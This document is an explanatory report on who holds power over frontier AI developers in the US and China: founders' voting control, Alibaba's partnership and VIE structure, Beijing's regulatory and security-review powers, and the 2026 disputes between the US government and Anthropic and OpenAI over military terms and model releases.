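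Regulators made Musk change course on Grok. In January 2026, people were using it to generate sexualized images of real women and children. Musk had reportedly complained to staff about restrictions on Grok's image generator, and he accused critics of looking for an excuse for censorship. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and authorities in Britain and California opened investigations. Within days, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. This is stronger evidence of a limit on Musk than any statement by a director, because he gave way after publicly resisting.

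SpaceX's board would struggle to do the same because it can't dismiss Musk without his consent. No lender is publicly known to have changed what xAI builds or releases either.

### Same votes, different habits

Musk and Zuckerberg each hold a majority of the votes at their companies. Musk's share is larger, but he intervenes in more detail than Zuckerberg because he chooses to leave less to others.

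| Company | What the founder leaves to others | What the founder does himself | What has changed the company's course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Running the laboratory, releases, contracts | Brin presses for priorities, staff and chips | Staff protest in 2018; competitors' progress |
| Meta | Some release decisions and daily research | Zuckerberg chooses leaders, recruits and sets the budget | Share price in 2022; lawsuits and political pressure over teenagers |
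| SpaceX (xAI) | Engineering work, with frequent changes of leader | Musk reorganizes teams and demands changes to answers | Regulators in January 2026 |

The contrast between the companies may be smaller than the evidence suggests. Musk complains about Grok in public, while Brin sends private messages and Zuckerberg's messages surfaced only because a state sued. Much of what is known about Google comes from anonymous employees, some of whom lost influence in the changes they describe. But the broad difference is hard to dispute, since Google's founders have left the chief executive's job to Pichai, while Zuckerberg and Musk still run their companies as chief executives.

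Delegation affects whom it's worth trying to persuade. A safety researcher at Google can take an objection to Kavukcuoglu or Pichai, and either might act on it without consulting a founder. At xAI, any decision to act on the same objection lasts only until Musk changes his mind. But whoever delegates authority can take it back, so delegation isn't a safeguard. Hassabis had years of practical independence and a Nobel Prize, but he couldn't prevent Google from absorbing more of his laboratory.

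### What staff can and can't change

Staff at Google, Meta and xAI have never had the kind of power over a founder that OpenAI's employees used in 2023, when they forced their board to rehire a chief executive. But Google's staff did once change the company's policy on military work. In 2018 thousands of them signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon. Google decided not to renew the contract and soon afterward promised not to build AI for weapons.

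The 2026 protest had far fewer signatures. By then OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had made similar deals with the Pentagon, so Google could argue that refusing would only hand the work to competitors. Employees who objected also had fewer places to work instead. Anthropic was the main exception, because it had kept its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

Employees who leave can hurt a company even if they aren't demanding anything. In one week of June 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer, who helped lead Gemini, to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Dean announced in August that he was leaving to start a company. Nolan's sources attributed the departures to burnout, frustration at falling behind, and the chance to get rich from shares in companies about to go public. Google responded with large retention bonuses for some staff. Departures for these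 reasons gave it no cause to change its military policy.

A founder with a voting majority can ignore all of this and keep his job, but if staff leave, he can't use their skills to build a better model. Staff therefore have the most influence over decisions that depend on their skills, such as which research to pursue. They have the least over agreements that executives only have to sign, such as the Pentagon deal for Gemini, which had already been built.

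Some of DeepMind's London employees are trying to gain more lasting influence. In May 2026 they began a campaign for union recognition, the first formal attempt at a frontier AI developer. Google declined to recognize the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service. The two sides soon disagreed about which employees the union should represent. Recognition through Britain's statutory procedure would entitle the union to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but Google could still sign military contracts without its agreement.

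## Who controls DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and other leading Chinese developers

Liang Wenfeng, the founder and chief executive of DeepSeek, controlled 99.7% of its equity in August 2026, more than any founder's share of the votes at Alphabet, Meta or SpaceX. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, took direct charge of the company's Qwen models in June. The Chinese government can stop both men from importing chips, selling to foreigners or leaving the country. In April 2026 it ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders.

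The steps used for American companies also work for Chinese ones, but fewer documents are available. Alibaba, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and MiniMax are listed in Hong Kong and publish annual reports. DeepSeek, Moonshot and ByteDance are private, so outsiders depend on company registration records, which list direct shareholders but not contracts, and on what other companies have to disclose. A robot maker and a luggage maker, for example, made two of the most useful disclosures about DeepSeek's ownership.

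### DeepSeek's shareholders

High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang also founded, paid for DeepSeek entirely with its own money until 2026, according to *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026). But Liang and a partnership he controlled owned DeepSeek's shares, so investors in High-Flyer's funds had no say in the laboratory.

DeepSeek first took outside money in June 2026, when it raised about 51 billion yuan ($7.5 billion). Liang put in about 20 billion yuan himself. Tencent contributed about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL and its affiliates about 5 billion, according to 金融界's *宇树科技IPO定价出炉* (2026), a Chinese financial site's report on the robot maker Unitree's IPO. Most outside investors had to invest through a limited partnership that Liang manages. Chinese law bars limited partners from running a partnership's affairs, and these investors also have no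 vote at DeepSeek. In return, they get preferential access to financial information and priority to invest in later rounds.

DeepSeek bought shares in Unitree's offering that August, and Unitree had to identify in its filing who controlled its strategic investors. DeepSeek stated that Liang held 31.0078% of its equity directly and controlled another 68.7129% through two partnerships, for a total of 99.7207%.

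A July filing by the luggage maker Anhui Korrun helps identify who owns the 0.2793% of DeepSeek that Liang doesn't control. Korrun disclosed that a fund it had invested in paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect 0.8265% of DeepSeek, which values the company at 350.88 billion yuan (AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026)). The National AI Industry Investment Fund, a state fund, reportedly invested about 980 million yuan and was the only outsider allowed to buy shares directly. At Korrun's valuation, that investment would buy the same 0.2793%. The outside investors together paid about 31 billion yuan, roughly 9% of the company's value, but only the state fund got shares outside Liang's control.

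The state fund's 0.28% stake is too small to outvote the other shareholders. A shareholders' agreement could still give the fund a veto or special access to information, and DeepSeek hasn't published one. The exception made for the fund shows that the state got better terms than Tencent did, but it doesn't show what powers those terms give the state.

A much larger round followed in October. *China's AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that DeepSeek twice raised its target. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* says the investors include some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. The August ownership figures predate this round. In August, DeepSeek was reportedly seeking a valuation of about 500 billion yuan before the new investment. At that price, $15 billion would buy about a sixth of the company. If every new investor received full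 voting rights and Liang bought nothing, he would still control about 83% of the votes.

### Who sets DeepSeek's research direction

Liang seems to set DeepSeek's direction himself. Before the June round closed, he told investors in an online meeting that DeepSeek wanted to do "anything relevant to enhance the intelligence" of AI models and had no interest in anything else, a source told Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. Investors who wanted quick profits could decline to invest, but those who joined couldn't vote for a different plan.

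Investors might gain influence over DeepSeek because it now spends far more than it earns. It spent about 11 billion yuan on computing infrastructure in the first seven months of 2026, against revenue of about 475 million, according to figures quoted in *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱* (黄, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. A company that needs new money every few months has to care what investors think. So far, though, investors have competed to get in. Some set up vehicles to resell their allocations, and one Hong Kong family office was offered DeepSeek stakes through eight different channels. Liang has begun vetting the final investors himself. Investors also can't sell for five years, so threatening to leave wouldn't help them.

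DeepSeek has started building software for AI agents in addition to its models. It recently advertised about 150 jobs on the team doing this work, when its whole staff numbered about 300. The move could be a concession to investors who want products, or Liang may think agents are the next step toward more capable AI. No investor is known to have demanded this work.

Liang therefore controls most of DeepSeek's decisions, both formally and in practice. He can replace its directors, and because he holds more than two-thirds of the votes, he can normally change its charter or approve a merger. Nobody else inside the company has enough votes to dismiss him.

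### The Alibaba Partnership

Alibaba's ordinary shares carry one vote each, but the Alibaba Partnership, a group made up mainly of senior managers, has the right to nominate a simple majority of the board. Shareholders vote on the nominees, and if they reject one, the partnership can appoint someone else to serve until the next annual meeting. Changing these rights requires 95% of the votes cast at a shareholders' meeting, so holders of just over 5% of those votes can block a change.

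The partners choose new partners themselves, so the partnership is more like the OpenAI Foundation's board than a founder with ten-vote shares. It also has a similar weakness as a check on management, because Wu is a partner and many of the people who could nominate directors to replace him work for him. Jack Ma and Joe Tsai, two of Alibaba's founders, have permanent places in the partnership, and Tsai chairs the board. In 2023 Tsai and Wu replaced Daniel Zhang, who had been both chairman and chief executive. The public record doesn't show how much of that decision came from the partnership and how much from the board.

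Foreign shareholders also face a legal problem that Alphabet's don't, because China restricts foreign ownership of internet businesses. Alibaba, like many Chinese technology companies, gets around this with variable interest entities (VIEs), companies that it controls by contract instead of by owning their shares. The arrangement has four parts:

1. Investors buy shares in Alibaba Group, which is registered in the Cayman Islands.
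2. Alibaba Group owns subsidiaries in China.
3. Separate Chinese companies hold the restricted licenses. Chinese citizens chosen from Alibaba's partners and managers own these companies on paper.
4. Those owners sign contracts that give Alibaba's subsidiaries the profits, the votes and an option to buy the shares.

The contracts work as long as the paper owners honor them and the government tolerates them. In 2010 and 2011, Ma moved Alipay, Alibaba's payment business, to a Chinese company he controlled and ended the contracts. Yahoo, which owned about two-fifths of Alibaba, said neither it nor the board had approved the transfer. Ma said he needed the transfer to get a payment license. The Chinese company's shareholders ended up with the business, and the foreign investors had to negotiate for compensation.

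### Who prevailed over Qwen

Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical leader, announced in early March 2026 that he was leaving. His announcement gave no reason, but Chinese press reports linked his departure to a plan to divide his team by function, which would have reduced his authority. 钛媒体's *林俊旸出走三个月后，阿里用Token Foundry结束了英雄时代* describes what followed as the end of an age of heroes and counts three reorganizations in ninety days.

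In the last of these changes, on June 8, Alibaba merged the unit that built Qwen with another laboratory to form a division called Token Foundry, led directly by Wu, as 凤凰网科技's *阿里巴巴成立Token Foundry事业部，由CEO吴泳铭负责* (2026) reported. Zhou Jingren, who had built the Qwen team from nothing, became Alibaba's chief scientist and was to set up a new research institute. By June 11, Chen Hang, who ran Alibaba's workplace app DingTalk, had also left, after what The Business Times' *Alibaba’s DingTalk chief departs after debate erupts over AI strategy* (2026) described as a debate over AI strategy.

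Demis Hassabis made a similar move at Google DeepMind two months after Zhou's. Zhou had joined the Alibaba Partnership in 2025, but membership didn't keep Qwen under his management. He may have wanted the new job, since he didn't publicly object.

Chen (2026), in *Alibaba forges Token Foundry as it hammers AI ambitions into shape*, concluded that the new division put Wu at the center of Alibaba's AI strategy. Events support that conclusion, since in about three months Qwen lost its technical leader and its senior manager, and Wu gained direct control of it. There is no public sign that the partnership or the board intervened, so they either agreed with him or left the matter to him. Two employees told The Information that Alibaba has since made Dayiheng Liu, a senior researcher, head of the Qwen language models (*Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team*). Liu now leads the technical work,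 but Wu can reorganize the division again.

### Moonshot

Registration records can be misleading about who owns a developer. The record for the main Chinese company of Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, lists the founder, Yang Zhilin, as the majority owner. But most of the investors' stakes are in an offshore parent, so they don't appear in the Chinese record. One investor, Alibaba, disclosed in its annual report for the year to March 2024 that it had spent about $800 million on roughly 36% of Moonshot.

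That figure is also out of date. Moonshot has raised money several times since, and by June 2026 it was worth $30 billion, according to Jiang. Alibaba's percentage stake has probably fallen, and its rights under Moonshot's shareholder agreements aren't public.

Moonshot's Kimi models compete with Alibaba's Qwen, so Alibaba would have had a motive to use any veto it held. But Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2 in July 2025 and has kept releasing competing models. Alibaba may have welcomed this, because it also makes money from selling computing power and gains when its stake in Moonshot rises in value. Still, its large investment hasn't visibly made Moonshot behave like a subsidiary.

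In November 2024, five investors in Yang's previous company, Recurrent AI, started arbitration in Hong Kong over whether he had obtained the consents he needed before founding Moonshot. They withdrew the case within weeks, and Yang kept his job. The dispute was about his obligations to an earlier company, so it is weak evidence of what Moonshot's own shareholders could do.

### ByteDance, Zhipu and MiniMax

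ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and developer of the Doubao chatbot, has said that its founder, Zhang Yiming, owns about a fifth of the company. He reportedly holds more than half of the votes. Zhang stepped down as chief executive in 2021, and Liang Rubo now runs the company. On paper, this resembles Alphabet, whose founders also hold most of the votes with a minority of the shares and have handed the chief executive's job to someone else.

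Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University and is a mainland Chinese company, so its investors own its shares directly instead of relying on VIE contracts. Nobody holds a majority of its votes. Government-backed funds from Beijing, Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu have invested in it, which gives the state more ways to influence Zhipu through ownership than it has at DeepSeek. But the funds belong to different local governments, each of which wants jobs and investment for its own area, and they don't necessarily vote together.

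MiniMax is closer to the American founder-controlled companies, because its founder, Yan Junjie, has shares with extra votes. Hong Kong's exchange rules limit such shares to ten votes each and cancel the extra votes when the holder dies or leaves the board. Unlike Elon Musk at SpaceX, Yan therefore can't pass his extra votes to his heirs.

### What the state can do on paper

State bodies hold special management shares, often called golden shares, in some Chinese internet companies. The stake is usually about 1% but carries rights that an ordinary 1% holder wouldn't have. In 2021 a company owned by state bodies, including a fund linked to the internet regulator, bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. A similar fund took 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary in 2023.

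Both stakes are in subsidiaries that run Chinese media and internet services, not in the parent companies. One director out of three can't win a vote alone, but can read the board papers and report their contents. There is no public evidence that either shareholder has used its position to decide what an AI model does or when the company releases it.

Communist Party committees are more common. The party's constitution calls for a party organization wherever three or more members work, and Chinese company law requires companies to provide the conditions for its activities. At state-owned companies, the party committee discusses and decides major questions. At private companies, the party's constitution gives it a weaker role, which includes guiding the company to obey the law and leading its trade union. It has no general right to choose a chief executive or veto a model. Officials may still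 use it to tell managers what they want, but such influence is rarely documented.

Regulators have much stronger powers than either. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In effect, the agency can keep a chatbot off the Chinese market even if the founder objects. The rules exempt research and development that isn't offered to the public in China, so they give the agency much less control over which models a laboratory trains.

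### When Beijing and the owners wanted different things

Founders and officials often agree, since both want Chinese AI to catch up with American AI. The cases below are more useful for judging who has control because the interests of the two groups differed, but the evidence ranges from an official order to guesswork.

Developers benefit when their researchers travel abroad to attend conferences, recruit and meet investors. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Some DeepSeek staff had reportedly handed in their passports. Chinese law lets the government stop citizens from leaving if it decides that their departure could harm national security, but the reports describe informal instructions, not orders under that law. Liang stayed away from the Paris AI summit in February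 2025, but he generally avoids publicity, so his absence is weak evidence that anyone stopped him.

After DeepSeek's R1 model became famous in January 2025, officials encouraged the company to train R1's successor on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's, the Financial Times reported. DeepSeek tried, and Huawei sent engineers to help, but the training runs kept failing. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's to run the finished model. This is the clearest known case of a Chinese developer not doing what officials had asked, though DeepSeek tried first and had a technical reason to stop.

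Beijing was firmer about new purchases. In September 2025 the internet regulator reportedly told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering an Nvidia chip designed for China. In January 2026 Beijing reportedly allowed some purchases of a more powerful Nvidia chip, the H200, under conditions. Officials had apparently accepted part of the companies' case, but they still decided who could buy.

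Chinese developers probably decide for themselves whether to publish their models' weights. Government policy favors open-source AI, which helps Chinese models spread abroad, but publishing weights also gives competitors a free product. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company wouldn't turn to closed models because he thought a strong technical community mattered more. Alibaba has published many Qwen models but withheld the weights of its flagship, Qwen3-Max, in 2025. No official is known to have punished Alibaba for that or ordered DeepSeek to publish. It is less clear that a company could publish a model that Beijing considered too dangerous or too valuable to give away.

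Manus makes AI agents that run on other companies' models, so it isn't a frontier developer, but its sale is the best test of who can sell a Chinese AI company to a foreign buyer. Its founders started it in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and closed most of its Chinese operation. In December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying the company, reportedly for more than $2 billion. China's commerce ministry began examining the deal in January 2026, and the authorities reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving China during the review.

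On April 27, 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, which runs China's security reviews of foreign investment, prohibited Meta's purchase and told the parties to undo it, although the owners had agreed to sell. Security review decisions are final under China's Foreign Investment Law, so the parties could not appeal to a court. Unlike the advice about travel and chips, this decision was public and made under a published law.

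| Decision | What Beijing seemed to want | What the owners seemed to want | Who prevailed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let researchers travel | Keep them in China | Contacts and recruits abroad | Probably Beijing | Reported instruction |
| Train DeepSeek's next model, 2025 | Huawei chips | Chips that worked | DeepSeek, after trying Huawei's | Reported instruction |
| Buy new Nvidia chips, 2025–26 | Fewer imports | More computing power | Beijing, with later exceptions | Reported instruction |
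| Publish model weights | Open models in general | Varies by company and model | The companies | Inference |
| Sell Manus to Meta, 2026 | No sale | A sale | Beijing | Official decision under law |

### Founder-run firms or a state with the final say

Some observers see these companies as founder-run firms that operate within political limits. On this view, a founder avoids politically sensitive subjects and runs the rest of the business as he likes. DeepSeek's June funding round fits this view well. Many had expected the state's main semiconductor fund to lead the round, Jiang reports, but Liang was the largest investor and kept almost all the votes. Wu's reorganization of Qwen and companies' differing choices about publishing weights also fit. If officials directed the laboratories in detail, they would have had little reason to let DeepSeek return to Nvidia's chips.

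Others think the party-state can overrule founders whenever it chooses. Their best evidence from before the AI boom is Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate. In October 2020 Jack Ma publicly criticized financial regulators. Ten days later they stopped Ant's record public offering, two days before trading was due to start. Ma's voting control of Ant didn't protect him, and in 2023 he gave it up. Regulators also had real worries about Ant's lending, so his criticism may not have been the only reason they acted.

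The two views differ most on whether the limits are known in advance. The Manus case seems to support the second view, since the company's founders had moved it abroad and agreed to sell it before Beijing forbade the sale. Defenders of the first view can reply that China's rules on foreign investment and technology exports were already several years old, and that a careful lawyer would have warned the founders. Both readings of the case are plausible, and the official announcement was too short to show which is right. The second view is also harder to test, because its supporters can explain any lack of intervention by saying that Beijing chose not to act.

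Aghion and Tirole's model helps explain why the state can have the final say and still leave so many decisions to founders. Officials can overrule Liang, but he knows far more than they do about which chips will train a model and which research is promising. China could lose one of its best laboratories if they overruled him on such questions. But officials need to know only who the buyer is to block a foreign sale.

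The view that founders run these companies therefore explains more of the decisions about research, staff, computing budgets and model weights, while the view that Beijing has the final say better explains foreign sales, chip imports, travel and the launch of chatbots in China. Beijing isn't publicly known to have removed the head of a leading AI developer, so its power to do that is untested, but Jack Ma's experience probably deters most founders from challenging it.

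DeepSeek's planned stock market listing will need the consent of both its founder, Liang, and the state. 黄 reports that the company has chosen a state-backed broker, CITIC Securities, to list it on Shanghai's STAR Market, where a founder's shares can carry up to ten votes each. Liang can use that rule to keep control while selling shares to the public. But the Shanghai exchange must approve the offering and China's securities regulator must register it, so officials can ask for changes before he sells any shares.

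## When the US government overrules a developer

Federal officials restricted access to frontier models twice in June 2026, although no company charter gives the US government a vote. Anthropic shut off its two newest models on the day it received a letter from the Commerce Department, and OpenAI delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request. The government had less success when it tried to change Anthropic's terms of use. The Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic and barred Claude from its systems, but Anthropic still hasn't agreed to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

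### The federal levers

| Lever | Legal basis | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Set terms for buying AI, or refuse to buy | The government's freedom to choose its suppliers | The Pentagon has demanded "any lawful use" terms since January 2026 |
| Exclude a supplier from national security systems | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, first enacted in 2010 | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic in March 2026; a California judge ruled against it in August |
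| Exclude a supplier's products as a supply-chain risk | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from a 2018 procurement law | The Pentagon excluded Claude in March 2026; an appeals court upheld this in September |
| Require an export license | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations | The Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026 |
| Compel a company to supply the government | Defense Production Act of 1950 | The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with it in February 2026 |
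| Ask for early access or a slower release | None needed; an executive order of June 2, 2026 provides for a voluntary framework | The White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in June 2026 |

### What Anthropic refused

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The dispute began that fall, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to wage war autonomously, and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI could do with data about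 Americans.

Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, because it couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and couldn't alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the new terms. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. This second threat implied that the government needed Claude, which conflicted with treating it as too dangerous to use.

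Amodei refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and several began to comply that day. About an hour after Trump's post, Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

That last sentence was potentially the most damaging. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply much of Anthropic's computing power and also work for the Pentagon, so the sentence, taken literally, would have made them choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The $200 million agreement mattered much less, since it was worth about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But the formal designation Anthropic received on March 4 was narrower, and the government's lawyer later told a judge that the wider ban was no longer part of the case, according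 to Lawfare.

Negotiations continued in the meantime. On the morning of March 4, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had called Anthropic an unacceptable security threat in a memo, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The designation therefore looks at least partly like a bargaining tactic.

### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticizing it, and that it had given the company no chance to respond before acting. She also found that Anthropic didn't meet the definition in § 3252, which concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system.

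The government's entire rationale was in Michael's four-page memo. By August, the government's lawyers had backed away from the memo's main claim, that Anthropic could secretly access models it had already delivered. Their remaining argument was that the Pentagon couldn't trust Anthropic.

The government can reasonably worry about trusting a developer, because nobody can fully predict a model's behavior by inspecting it, and a developer that objected to a military mission could in principle train its objections into the next model. But as Lin pointed out, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it, and the government didn't explain in the record why those tests would miss such objections.

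The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result under § 4713, ruling 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully controlling something and "deny" to mean declining to grant it. Under that reading, a contractor's actions could make it a supply-chain risk even if it had no bad motive.

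Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had been worried about deliberate sabotage through deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk merely by being willing and able to enforce contractual limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

The Pentagon had told the appeals court that the California ruling concerned a separate decision under a different law, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). Both rulings can therefore stand for now, but the judges also disagreed about the Constitution. The D.C. Circuit's majority found that Hegseth had acted within constitutional limits, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

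On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not announced a decision on the request by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He noted that the full court had reversed rulings favoring the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

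### What the Pentagon could and couldn't impose

The Pentagon could stop buying Claude, order its own staff to remove it within 180 days and keep contractors from using it in their work for the military. It needed no designation to stop buying Claude, and Lin agreed that it was free to choose its suppliers. But it couldn't make Anthropic sign the new terms, and none of its measures changed who ran the company or what its researchers worked on.

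Unlike most decisions, this dispute shows what each side controlled, because the two openly wanted different things. The Pentagon decided which models it would use and Anthropic decided what it would agree to, but neither could make the other's decision.

Hegseth directed Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months while the department switched suppliers, and Trump threatened the company with criminal consequences if it didn't help. But Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the switch, so this didn't test whether the government could force Anthropic to work for it. Invoking the Defense Production Act would have tested that, but Hegseth never did, so it is still unclear whether the government can use the act to make a developer supply a model without restrictions.

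The pressure also had a drawback for the government. In April, Anthropic's new Mythos model proved so good at finding security flaws that officials wanted access to it. According to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency and NASA deployed it within weeks of the supposedly permanent ban on Anthropic's technology. A developer with a much better model has some bargaining power even with the government, but only until a competitor catches up.

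### How other developers answered

Anthropic's competitors accepted military terms that it had rejected. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the Pentagon on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. Google agreed in April to let the Pentagon use Gemini for any lawful government purpose, and xAI made a similar deal. Meta had let US defense agencies use its Llama models since November 2024, more than a year before Hegseth introduced the new terms.

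The public record is clearest about who decided at Anthropic. Amodei himself negotiated with Michael and announced the refusal, and there is no public record of a board vote. It isn't clear who gave final approval at Google, OpenAI or xAI, though a chief executive can usually settle such deals without the board.

Some OpenAI and Google employees, writing in their personal capacities, filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit supporting Anthropic, contrary to their own companies' positions. Google still signed its contract the next month.

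Anthropic's refusal gave it little power over military policy, partly because it had competitors. Hegseth told Amodei that many other suppliers had never raised the concerns Anthropic did. Anthropic could refuse to let the Pentagon use Claude for certain purposes, but it couldn't stop the Pentagon from using other models for them.

### Two interventions in June 2026

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
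| Models | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, already in use | GPT-5.6, not yet released |
| Instrument | Commerce Department letter requiring a license | Request from two White House offices |
| Response | Cut off all users on June 12, the day of the letter | Limited the first release, on June 26, to about 20 companies |
| Outcome | Controls lifted June 30; access restored July 1 | General release on July 9 |

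The government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. It required a license before any foreign national could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off all users. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the government seemed to be worried about a way around Fable's safeguards but had provided only verbal evidence. Anthropic argued that the method exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find.

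Outsiders can't tell who was right about the danger, because Anthropic had an interest in downplaying it and the government didn't publish its evidence. The episode is more informative about who had control. After weeks of testing in which the government took part, Anthropic's executives decided that the models were safe enough to release. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, overruled them with one letter.

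The legal basis for the letter was doubtful. Commerce often uses such letters to stop American companies from exporting chips to particular Chinese buyers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains, but it had never used one this broadly. For this letter, Commerce relied on its power to control emerging technologies and on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two problems. Commerce had not previously treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely isn't an export.

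A customer with employees in Canada sued over the letter, while Anthropic complied and negotiated. A lawsuit by Anthropic might not have restored access any sooner. It had waited 17 days for a preliminary injunction in the Pentagon case, about as long as the 18 days Commerce took to lift the export controls. Because the government can act this quickly, its power can be effective even if a judge would eventually reject it.

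In return for Commerce lifting the controls, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic didn't keep its commitments. The government kept some influence over models that Anthropic hadn't yet built.

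The Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 but did not order it to. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. Sam Altman discussed the model with Lutnick on June 24 and told his staff about the limited release that day. According to Quartz, he wrote in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

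OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary but said that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. Anthropic had just lost two models overnight, so OpenAI had good reason to expect something similar if it refused. But a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the order to Anthropic. The Information reported that Altman told employees that agreeing was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible, which he could have said whether OpenAI was cooperating willingly or out of fear.

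The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, then tested GPT-5.6, and the government cleared it on about July 8, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but didn't describe them, according to Smillie's *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* (2026). These may have been substantial changes to the model's safeguards or minor ones to the release plan.

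The administration was divided over these interventions. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that restricting access to the best American models would undercut the president's strategy for winning the AI race. So a developer can't rely on today's officials to use these powers the same way next year.

### What Washington can't yet order

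Stopping a release is different from directing research. The government did not tell a developer which model to train, how to divide its computing power or whom to employ in any of these actions. The export letter came closest, because it kept Anthropic's foreign staff from using the company's best models. Lutnick exempted those employees from the controls on Mythos 5 after two weeks, on June 26, but the controls on Fable 5 lasted until June 30. Withholding a license could also make a line of research unprofitable, but OpenAI and Anthropic could keep training new models while they negotiated over existing ones.

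As of early December 2026, no federal law required a license to develop or release a frontier model. Under the voluntary framework in Trump's June executive order, developers can give the government up to 30 days' early access. China, by contrast, requires security assessments of public chatbots. The state attorneys general who obtained commitments from OpenAI relied on their powers over charities, and those powers don't apply to companies without a nonprofit parent.

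Some chief executives want the government to have more formal power. Amodei favors a federal agency that could block a release immediately, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Demis Hassabis proposes an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision, with reviews that start voluntary and could become mandatory. Altman prefers an international forum led by the United States. Critics suspect that large companies could meet such rules much more easily than their smaller competitors.

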